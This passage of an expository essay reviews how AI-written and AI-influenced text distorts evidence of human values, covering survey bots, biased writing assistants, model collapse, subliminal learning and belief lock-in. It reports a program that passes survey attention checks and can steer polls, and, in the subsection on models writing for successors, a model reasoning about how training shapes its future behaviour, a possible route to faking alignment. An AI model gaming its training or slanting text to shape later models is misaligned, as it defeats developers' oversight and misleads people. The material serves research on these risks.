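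### Annotators and survey respondents

Evidence that researchers gather directly from people has become less reliable because some people use language models to answer. In an early study from 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts, and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. Summaries contain few opinions, but developers also pay people to judge which of two answers is better. If an annotator asks a chatbot which answer is kinder and reports its choice, the developer records the model's judgment as a human rating.

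*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 sample from Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies. In that sample, 34.3 per cent said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Westwood also built a program that uses a language model to complete a whole survey as an invented American with a given age, income and education. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions that survey companies use to catch bots and careless respondents. Its answers were consistent with each other, and Westwood could instruct it to push a poll's result in a chosen direction. In an evenly split poll of 1,000 people, 50 such respondents would move the result from 50 to 52 per cent.

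A model's post-training can affect its survey answers even when it is playing a character. Westwood gave the program a standard questionnaire about whether people want to see society's institutions destroyed. The program never agreed with two of the statements, whichever character it played, probably because post-training discourages models from endorsing such things. A small change to the instructions fixed this. A learner that relied on a survey filled with responses from unmodified programs would conclude that almost nobody holds these views.

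Westwood's experiment shows what is possible, but later work suggests it is still uncommon. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study funded by Prolific collected about 4,800 responses through twelve companies and flagged fewer than 1 per cent as probably not human. Among 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, it flagged about 16 per cent. Those responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while real chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers therefore blamed old-fashioned scripted bots.

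Prolific's detector correctly classified all 125 surveys that AI systems completed in a test and all 124 that people completed. The test covered only ordinary chatbots and one agent that Prolific built itself, so it doesn't show how well the detector would catch a program designed to avoid it. Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and has not let outsiders examine the detector. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, which probably made its samples cleaner than most.

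A letter published by ResearchDMR argues that Westwood's result is narrower than his title suggests, because passing the checks in one survey is easier than keeping up a false identity at a company that tracks each participant's devices and history over many studies. Others think dishonest people are the larger problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes people in other countries who answer surveys for money, often with little English, and whose answers look like a bot's. Such answers are as misleading as a machine's for someone trying to learn what Americans value.

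Fully automated respondents seem rare on well-run platforms, while real people who use AI to help write their answers seem much more common. A participant may answer multiple-choice questions honestly but have a chatbot write the paragraph explaining those answers. An AI system learning why people hold their views depends on those explanations.

### Suggestions that change what people write

Writing assistants can change people's opinions as well as their wording. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others received suggestions for continuing their sentences from a model set up either to favour or to criticise social media.

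Compared with people who had no assistant, those with the favourable one were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant. Haste explains part of the effect, which was larger among those who finished quickly, but it remained among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

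In a survey at the end of the session, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted answers by a similar amount in the other direction. Few participants noticed the bias. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced. The experiment can't show whether the change in opinion lasted, and the models were deliberately one-sided, unlike most commercial assistants.

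An assistant without any deliberate slant can still pull writing towards what is normal in its training text. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about a favourite food, a festival or holiday and a public figure, and to compose an email asking for leave. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to help with the topic. When someone began a sentence about their favourite food, the model often suggested pizza or sushi, and for a favourite festival it suggested Christmas.

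With these suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and the Indian essays moved further towards American writing than the American essays moved towards Indian writing. A simple program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6 per cent of the time without the suggestions and 83.5 per cent with them. For the emails, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Correcting grammar did not explain the change, since the suggestions reduced errors no more for Indians than for Americans.

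The researchers compare two essays about Diwali. The one written without suggestions describes worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and venerating cows, while the one written with suggestions mentions lights, sweets, presents and happiness. Nothing in the second essay is false, but a learner would gather from it mainly that Diwali is a pleasant family occasion, and would need the first to learn that it is an act of worship.

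Agarwal and colleagues tested suggestions of at most ten words, but chatbots now write whole drafts, which users seldom change much. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, participants edited only 23 per cent of the model's paragraphs, mostly lightly. They preferred the model's paragraph to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

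Readers nevertheless got a different impression of the writers. On scales of 0 to 100, the model's paragraphs made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, but 3.7 points less angry. The paragraphs also made them seem more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities. Most participants disliked the idea that AI might make their politics look more extreme, but warning a new group about this had no reliable effect on how much they edited or which version they chose.

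Röttger and colleagues then had the model produce several drafts and used a program to choose the one that best preserved the writer's position. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but writers also preferred the model's version less often, in 49 per cent of cases instead of 59. Developers who train assistants to please users therefore have little reason to prevent the distortion.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9 per cent higher among people who had the chatbot write much of the essay than among people without one. Participants decided how much to use it, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. This result and Röttger's can both be right, because Röttger's participants had told the model which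 side they were on, and it argued that side more forcefully than they had. A model that receives only a question tends to give a balanced answer, because developers train it to. A learner reading both kinds of text could overestimate how strongly people with a view hold it and how many people have no view.

Asking for small corrections does not fully protect the writer's meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready. A model asked to fix only the grammar reversed the first claim, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". Models that made general revisions also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and replaced personal experience with statistics and logical argument. For an AI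 learning human values, accounts of what happened to someone and how they felt about it would be the hardest evidence to replace.

People who edit machine-written drafts to match their own style only partly succeed. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants' edited drafts were still closer to other participants' edited drafts than to what the same person had written alone.

### Why a detector cannot settle whose view it is

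A detector looks for traces of a model in the wording, but a text is evidence of its author's values only if it would have been different had the author held other values. In the earlier example, Ana's praise for the quiet raised the probability that she cares about it from 30 to 77 per cent. If she dictated that praise and a chatbot only polished it, the probability should still be 77 per cent. If she asked for "a nice review" and the chatbot would have praised the quiet whatever she thought, it should stay at 30 per cent, even though a detector could flag both reviews with equal confidence.

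A detector could also miss a view that came from a model. Someone in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues might read a few suggestions in favour of social media, accept none of them, and then type a favourable sentence of her own. The detector would correctly classify her sentence as human-written, and the survey results suggest that she might by then believe it. Whether the opinion counts as hers depends on how she came to hold it, which cannot be determined from her wording.

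Visokay and colleagues likewise warn that a detector's flag supports a much narrower claim than one about who wrote the text. They mention that in October 2026 the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review because a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denied using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

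A developer that deletes every flagged page would therefore lose Ana's dictated review as well as the fifty reviews the café owner invented. Ana's instructions to the chatbot would distinguish her review from the invented ones, but they stay in her chat history, and the café's website publishes only the finished text.

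## What happens to values when models learn from model output

If the fifty reviews that a chatbot invented for the café owner enter a later model's training corpus, that model learns what customers like partly from an earlier model's output. A third model may then train on reviews that the second one writes. Researchers call each model in such a series a generation. Their best-known worry is model collapse, the loss of variety and rare content when models train repeatedly on model output. In a corpus used as evidence of human values, the rare content includes the opinions of small minorities.

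### How model collapse works

Suppose a developer trains a model on human text, has it write a new dataset, trains a second model on that dataset, and keeps repeating the process. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, identify three ways each step can lose information. A dataset is finite, so rare content may be missing from it by chance. A model may be too simple for the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Training may also fail to find the best version of the model. The next model learns these errors as if they were features of human writing.

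Rare content disappears first, in a stage that Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original text and often varies much less.

In their general description, training data can come from three places:

next dataset = α × (new model's output) + β × (previous dataset) + γ × (original data)

The weights add up to 1, and the proofs set α at 1, so each model learns only from the one before it. In one proof, each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one's curve. The curve eventually narrows to a single point, while its expected distance from the original data grows without limit. If the data were opinions about how much privacy matters, all the invented authors would end up giving the same answer, and it could be one that few real people gave.

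The researchers also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage in that text, and fine-tuned the next generation on the continuations. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real Wikipedia passages rose from 20 to 28. When they also trained each generation on a random tenth of the original, the damage was minor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled remarks about Revival architecture, and the fifth generation wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

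These models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing one at random. Beam search discards unusual text even when the dataset is large enough to contain it. The experiment therefore combines sampling error with a systematic bias toward common text, and the two affect minority views very differently.

### When developers keep the original text

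Developers seldom throw away their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. They compared replacing the dataset with each generation's output against adding that output to all the earlier data.

With replacement, models of every size got worse at predicting held-out stories over the generations, but with accumulation they stayed as good or improved. Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with an ever larger number of new ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

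A simple mathematical model explains the difference. When data are replaced, each generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. When data accumulate, the errors of the i-th generation affect only about 1/i of the dataset and add about 1/i² to the squared error. In units of the first generation's contribution, the total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

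The sum never exceeds 1.64, however long the loop runs. If each round instead replaces the whole dataset with a larger one, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

This is strong evidence against the prediction that models will become useless, but weaker evidence that they will preserve minority opinions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories at a kindergarten reading level, so the stories contained few unusual views to lose. The researchers also measured average performance, which can hide a large loss on rare text. If a model's average loss (its prediction error) is 3, and its loss on the 1 per cent of texts that express a certain view doubles to 6, the average rises only to 3.03.

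An average can hide the loss of small details, as an experiment with images suggests. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of models on a dataset of 200,000 faces. The error still rose slowly when each model's output was added to the existing data instead of replacing it. The generated faces continued to vary in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. An opinion that one person in a hundred holds could be lost in the same way.

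Keeping old text also can't teach a model how people's values have changed since they wrote it.

### What the dispute is about

Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight in 28 papers. In one disputed result, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as evidence that collapse is avoidable, because the error had stopped rising.

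Schaeffer, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues argue that the most catastrophic forecasts depend on developers deleting all their earlier data. They consider this unrealistic, since developers add new data and try to improve its quality. But even these leading critics of the collapse story expect real harm to rare content, which is the part of the story that matters most for learning people's values. They note that losing this content may hurt marginalised groups most.

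Even a small amount of synthetic text may limit what a developer gains from more data. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that in regression, a simpler task in which a model predicts a number, larger datasets can stop improving performance when as little as 1 per cent of the training data is synthetic. Avoiding collapse does not prevent all damage. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), Kazdan and colleagues found that a model at the end of an accumulating loop is worse than one trained purely on real data.

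The kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which studied a single round of training, found substantial benefits from mixing natural text with machine rephrasings of it. Textbooks written from scratch by a model often made performance worse, even when mixed with a large share of natural text. This distinction seems likely to matter for values too, because a rephrased complaint can keep the complainant's opinion, while the opinions in a model-written textbook come largely from the model.

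The dispute over model collapse had narrowed by 2026 but had not ended. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes collapse as real and well grounded in theory, but cites work that finds many catastrophic scenarios unrealistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data is critical to keeping models stable.

### How chance removes a view

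Suppose that 1 per cent of texts argue that a city should take down all its street cameras. A random sample of 100 texts contains none of them with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or 37 per cent. A model that learned only from this sample and copied its proportions exactly would never express the view, and neither would any later model that learned only from its output. If the view survives, it may make up 1, 2 or 3 per cent of the next 100 texts, and the next generation faces a similar lottery.

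If this continues long enough, a single view takes over. Chance favours neither side, so a view that starts at 1 per cent keeps an average share of 1 per cent across many runs. Since every run ends with the view at either 0 or 100 per cent, it must take over in 1 per cent of runs and disappear in the other 99 per cent. Shumailov and colleagues give the general form of this result. It also applies to majorities, so if 60 per cent of the texts approve of the cameras and 40 per cent object, approval disappears in 40 per cent of runs.

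The risk that a view disappears by chance depends heavily on how many texts express it. If a sample contains c of these texts on average, the probability that it contains none is about e^−c. This is 37 per cent when c is 1, as in the example, but less than 1 in 20,000 when c is 10. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) reports that the time a series of models takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original corpus. By the same reasoning, a view expressed in 10,000 documents should last about 10,000 times as long as one expressed in a single document. Developers train perhaps a few generations a year, so chance is no serious threat to such a common view, but it does threaten something like a village's opinion of its landlord that survives in two letters.

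### How selection removes a view

People who write with a chatbot often ask for several drafts and publish the one they like best. Suppose a model writes two drafts each time, and its user always picks a draft expressing the majority view whenever there is one. A view that appears in 10 per cent of drafts then survives only when both drafts express it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. If the next model learns only from the published drafts, the view falls to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 per cent in the next round. The objection to the cameras would fall from 40 per cent to 16 per cent, then 2.6 per cent, then 0.07 per cent.

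A larger sample doesn't help, because the change comes from selection. Unlike chance, which can make a view more or less common, selection shifts it in the same direction every time.

Real preferences are less one-sided. If p is the minority view's share of the drafts, and a minority draft beats a majority draft with probability w, the share among published drafts is

p² + 2p(1 − p)w

When w is 0.5, this equals p, so the view's share stays the same. When w is 0.4, a view that starts at 10 per cent falls to 8.2 per cent after one round. The table compares this mild preference with the strict rule. It also shows the results of the strict rule when half of each generation's training text is human writing in which the view keeps its 10 per cent share.

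| Round | Majority draft always wins | Majority draft wins 60% of the time | Majority draft always wins, half the text is human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| 10 | Practically 0% | 1.2% | 5.1% |

Human text prevents the view from disappearing, but it would still appear in the training mixture at about half its true frequency. The developer would also need to know which half of the mixture people wrote.

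Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the general theory. Their motivating example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge a favourite, and one public dataset contains only enlarged pictures. In the theory, a person chooses an output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) measures how much people like it. If people choose from a very large number of outputs each time, a round of selection and training changes the model's probabilities as follows:

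P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) × e^r(x)

With the 60–40 preference in the table, this would reduce a view's share from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent after ten rounds, compared with 1.2 per cent when people choose between two drafts.

The same kind of formula describes post-training on human ratings. Ordinary post-training includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but here the equivalent penalty weakens with every round. People who just publish their favourite drafts are therefore training later models to suit their taste, even if no developer asks them for a rating.

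Ferbach and colleagues proved that if the models learn only from selected output, the average score approaches the highest available and the variation in scores vanishes. Different outputs can remain if people like them equally well, but anything people like less disappears. If the training mixture still includes real data, the model's output stays within a bounded distance of the original distribution but still moves towards what people like.

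The output people like best may not express the view most of them hold. People might prefer a draft saying that both sides have a point to drafts that praise or condemn the cameras, even if few residents hold that opinion. After repeated selection, the model could write almost nothing else about cameras. A learner trained on the result would wrongly infer what people think from what they find agreeable to publish. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, participants usually preferred the model's paragraph to their own, so selection can also favour machine text over human text.

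A strategic author can also take part in the selection by publishing only the drafts that serve a cause. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested hostile selection on a set of small images. Under ordinary selection, the model produced more and more aeroplanes, which the simulated users liked best. Under hostile selection, adding real images pulled the output back towards the original mixture, but a limited amount was not enough to defend the model. The result may not carry over to text, where an advocate competes with many other people who select drafts for their own reasons.

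### Whether biases grow

A model can also strengthen an existing bias by learning from its own writing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model trained on another's output may exaggerate that model's social biases, and that the exaggeration may compound with each round of training. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this for stereotypes about gender and work.

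Researchers trained a model with 500 million parameters on about 28,000 human-written professional biographies, then trained five further generations, each on biographies that the previous one had written. In one version of the experiment, the model completed real biographies from their opening words. In another, it read three real examples and wrote a new biography. The researchers mainly measured the difference in how well the model recognised professions in men's and women's biographies, with 0 meaning no difference. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check the model's abilities.

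| Generation | Gender gap, completed biographies | Gender gap, new biographies | MMLU, completed | MMLU, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human text | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 39.5% | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 35.5% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 33.8% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 32.1% | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first generation supports this, since the gap widened while general knowledge hardly changed. Later generations give less clear support. When the model completed real biographies, the gap generally kept growing, but the model's knowledge was also declining. When it wrote new biographies, the gap rose and then returned almost to where it began. By then the model was scoring about 25 per cent on a test with four options per question,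 about the same as guessing. Its smaller gap need not mean that it had become fairer, because a model that has trouble recognising anyone's profession may make similar mistakes about men and women.

The researchers also point out that perplexity improved throughout, but they measured it on each generation's own training text. The improvement may only mean that the text written by earlier models was easier to predict than human writing, and a developer who relied on perplexity would have seen no problem.

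The experiment used one small model, a narrow set of documents and a loop that discarded each generation's biographies after use. It also measured associations rather than moral judgments. A model may associate nursing with women and still advise a hospital to ignore gender when it hires. The results don't justify inferring that political or moral opinions grow stronger in the same way, especially since post-training addresses many of those opinions directly.

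### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In the cases above, a reader could in principle find the view or the bias in the text. But Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can sometimes pass between models through text that never mentions it, an effect they call subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says the cat.

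Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also showed it in a smaller open model. It failed when teacher and student came from different base models, the pretrained models that developers turn into chatbots. They argue that training on a teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's if both started with the same parameters, and that the numbers have no special meaning for a model with different ones.

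The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If this is right, ordinary full training may not transmit traits this way. But the paper mostly studies open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the models that showed the effect most reliably.

Subliminal learning therefore seems a greater risk when a developer fine-tunes a model on the output of a closely related model than when it pretrains a new model on web text. The new model starts from newly initialized parameters, and the machine-generated text in its corpus comes from many different models. Filtering out statements of opinion would not protect against subliminal learning when a model is fine-tuned on a close relation's output.

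Developers can also pass values on in a less mysterious way, because how they train today's chatbots affects the text those chatbots leave behind. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for current models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. OpenAI says its model behaviour specification looks only zero to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its equivalent to change in important ways. If Forethought is right, a company's temporary rule could still influence models after the company replaces it.

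### The loop that runs through people

Keeping human writing in the corpus protects a view only if people keep expressing it. A chatbot may change what its users believe, as the one-sided assistants seemed to do in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. If so, the users' later writing reflects the change and enters the next corpus as human text.

Ferbach and colleagues assume that people's tastes stay the same while models adapt to them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption, so the users and the model change each other until both settle. The paper identifies two risks, a drift in what people prefer and a loss of diversity. Mixing real data into the training helps stabilise the process. A developer can also choose and weight these data to steer where the model and the users end up. The same method could protect people's original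 preferences or replace them with ones the developer prefers.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and colleagues propose that this kind of loop could entrench a belief permanently. An AI learns what people believe, repeats it to them, and then learns from people whom it has made more confident. The researchers define lock-in as irreversible entrenchment, and in their mathematical model it depends on a threshold:

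(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

N is the number of agents, λ₁ measures how much people trust the AI, and λ₂ measures how much the AI trusts people. The researchers ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the left side. At 0.9, the group's belief approached the truth. At 1.0, it still tended towards the truth but became overconfident. At 1.1, it settled on a false value in every simulation.

The threshold resembles the point at which an epidemic starts to grow. The AI gathers a little evidence from each of many people, who then treat its conclusion as new evidence even though it includes their own earlier opinions. Below the threshold, this recycled evidence fades and new observations can correct the group, but above it, the recycled evidence grows with each cycle. With 1,001 agents, λ₁ and λ₂ need to be only about 0.03 each to reach the threshold, so a widely used AI could cause lock-in even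 if nobody trusted it much.

Qiu and colleagues also examined people's conversations with GPT models. Diversity fell suddenly after new versions were released and stayed lower, as their hypothesis predicts. But a new version may also attract different users. If it is much better at programming, more programmers will use it and ask similar questions, even if nobody's beliefs have changed. A lasting fall in diversity also does not establish lock-in, because a few years of conversations cannot show that a change is irreversible.

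The simulated agents also depend on each other far more than people do. Residents who live with street cameras learn about them from experience, neighbours and newspapers, as well as from chatbots. They may also come to agree because someone gave them a good argument, which would show up as a loss on a measure of diversity.

A deeper difficulty in applying the model to values is that there is no true answer about what residents want apart from the residents themselves. The simulations have a true answer, so the researchers can tell when the group has gone wrong. But if a chatbot gradually persuades residents to like the cameras, and the next model reports that they like them, the report is accurate. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on how the chatbot persuaded them and whether they would endorse the change if they knew about it, and testing the next model's accuracy doesn't measure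 either of these.

### Whether models could write for their successors

All of these loops can occur without a model intending anything. However, a model could become a strategic author if it recognised that its output might become training data and chose what to write for its effect on later models.

The evaluation group Apollo Research found the first of these abilities in GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, while reading records of standard tests. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it also considered what kind of agent to be in future when deciding how to act. The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to provoke such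 reasoning.

GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developer's goals. This concerns the researchers because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of the model's attempts to work out how it was being scored during reinforcement learning. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on LessWrong, adds that models sometimes describe the later versions they might influence as their future selves.

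This is evidence about how a model reasons when it thinks it may be in training, where a developer might reinforce its actions directly. It is very little evidence about text that reaches the web. A model writing a café review for a customer does not control whether she publishes it, a crawler collects it or a filter keeps it. Højmark and Newman report no case of a model slanting an article or a review to influence a future corpus.

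A model with such an aim would have one advantage over human authors, because millions of people publish what it writes. Its copies could promote the same values without communicating, since the same model tends to make similar choices when given similar requests. But an accidental preference would spread in the same way, so a consistent slant in a model's published text would not show that the model intended it. A better test would be to give a model the same writing task many times, tell it in half the cases that its text will enter a training corpus, and compare the opinions in the two sets of drafts.

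## Ways to keep text usable as evidence of human values

A learner often can't determine whether the opinion in a single post came from a resident, a campaign or a chatbot. It can still use a large collection of posts to estimate what people think, given the share each kind of author wrote.

### What a mixture of authors can show

Suppose 1,000 posts discuss a plan to close a city's main street to cars, and 700 of them favour it. If 400 of those 700 came from one campaign, the other 600 posts split evenly, so sincere support among people who post is 50 per cent. In general, if the campaign wrote a share c of all the posts and always favoured the plan,

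sincere support = (0.7 − c) / (1 − c)

If c is known only to lie between 20 and 50 per cent, sincere support could be anywhere from 62.5 per cent (0.5 / 0.8) down to 40 per cent (0.2 / 0.5), so a learner can't determine whether most of these people want the street closed. More posts from the same mixture would not narrow this range, because it comes from not knowing c. They would only reduce the margin of error on the 70 per cent figure, from about 3 points with 1,000 posts to about a tenth of a point with a million.

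Economists call this partial identification, because the data narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, describes work by Horowitz and Manski on samples that contain false data. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) restates their result for a researcher who knows only the largest share that could be false. If a campaign wrote at most 40 per cent of the posts and the learner doesn't know which side the campaign took, sincere support could be anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent.

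The survey also separates false data that are unrelated to the true answers from false data that may depend on them. The second kind is harder to correct. Suppose the 400 posts came from city employees whose managers told them to praise the plan. The learner has no evidence of what those employees think, so support among all 1,000 people could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

Real collections also contain opinions that came from a model, which gives a mixture of three kinds of author:

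P(text) = s × P(text | sincere) + c × P(text | strategic) + m × P(text | machine)

The shares s, c and m add up to 1. An author counts as a machine here only if the model supplied the opinion. So Ana's dictated review is sincere even though a chatbot worded it, and posts that a campaign ordered from a chatbot are strategic. If chatbots supplied the opinions in 100 of the 600 posts that the campaign didn't write, and 80 of those 100 favour the plan, sincere support falls to 220 of 500, or 44 per cent. To calculate this, the learner needs two of the shares and the rate at which chatbots favour the plan, none of which it can get from the posts alone.

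### Outside information that settles the shares

A learner sometimes has a sample of text known to come from a campaign, such as the copies that Piro filed with the US Department of Justice. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) examines what can be inferred from such a sample about the campaign's share of a larger collection. The sample alone gives only an upper limit on that share. Suppose a slogan appears in 30 per cent of the campaign's posts and in 15 per cent of all 1,000 posts in the collection. The campaign can't have written more than 0.15 / 0.30 = 50 per cent of the collection, because more than 500 campaign posts would include more than 150 with the slogan, and the whole collection has only 150.

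The limit equals the true share only if nobody outside the campaign uses the slogan. Most methods assume that the known text has a feature that other text lacks, but campaigns want their supporters to repeat their slogans. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) points out that researchers generally can't test such assumptions on the mixture itself.

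Checking a small part of the collection by hand can be enough to determine the campaign's share. Suppose investigators trace the 150 posts that contain the slogan and find that the campaign wrote 120 of them, or 80 per cent. A theorem by Zhu and colleagues then gives the campaign's share of the whole collection as 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent, without anyone tracing the other 850 posts. If the investigators could establish only that the campaign wrote at most 90 per cent of the posts with the slogan, the upper limit on its share would still fall from 50 to 45 per cent. The method fails if the known sample is unrepresentative, for example because the campaign declared its mildest posts and hid the rest.

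A platform's account records or a campaign's invoices could also reveal the share. All of this information comes from outside the text, and most of it belongs to companies that have no duty to give it to a developer.

### Modelling an author's purpose

Even a text with a known purpose can be evidence of its author's values if the learner allows for that purpose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour, from switching a robot off to giving it an instruction, as a choice among options. To interpret the choice, the learner needs to know what else the person could have done and what robot behaviour each option stands for. For example, a robot could obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay still. A learner that considers this unused instruction can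 infer that the person did not want the robot to stay still.

The same approach extends to published writing if the learner adds the author's purpose:

P(text | values, purpose) ∝ exp(β × value to the author of what the text should achieve)

The learner compares the text with others the author could have written, then averages over the possible purposes, weighting each by how likely it is. If the author who wrote that privacy deserves a weight of 1.0 was reporting his belief, he gives privacy absolute priority. If he was trying to raise an average, he would have written 1.0 whether he believed 0.7 or 0.9. A learner that considers both purposes can conclude that he values privacy more than most people do, but should remain unsure how much more.

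Assuming the wrong purpose leads to wrong conclusions. Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who is only going somewhere is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts out thinking that grass is as likely to be allowed as forbidden, then sees the person use the pavement. If it assumes she is only going somewhere, it should put the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, and it is wrong whenever grass was allowed and she happened to prefer the pavement.

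Their proof that the literal assumption is safer needs only two conditions. The robot must respond as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, and a literal robot must do at least as well with a person who teaches as with one who doesn't. The first condition implies that, with a non-teacher, a literal robot does at least as well as a robot that expects a teacher. Combined with the second, this means that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a robot that mistakes a non-teacher for a teacher.

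The experiment supported the literal assumption more strongly than the proof did. Sixty online workers crossed grids of coloured tiles, some of which carried a points penalty, and in half of the conditions they were told that a learner would study their route. Even when people knew they were teaching, the literal robot inferred the penalties slightly better than the robot that assumed teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people varied. The teaching model fitted behaviour better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of those asked to teach.

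Milli and Dragan also show that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse at inferring what they want. In their example, one model assigns nine observations four times the probability that a rival does, but the rival assigns a higher probability to the true objectives behind them. The first model does well on behaviour that only one kind of person shows, which any model would interpret correctly. The rival does better on behaviour that both kinds show, where the inference is difficult. Pretraining rewards only prediction, so a language model's skill at continuing people's posts doesn't establish that it can infer why they wrote them.

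The proof covers people who want the machine to succeed, so it does not justify reading campaigns literally. Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, under reasonable assumptions, the error in the inferred values grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Without those assumptions, an adversary can construct small biases in behaviour that make the error in the inferred values arbitrarily large. Innocent exaggeration is therefore much easier to tolerate than a bias that somebody designed with the learner in mind.

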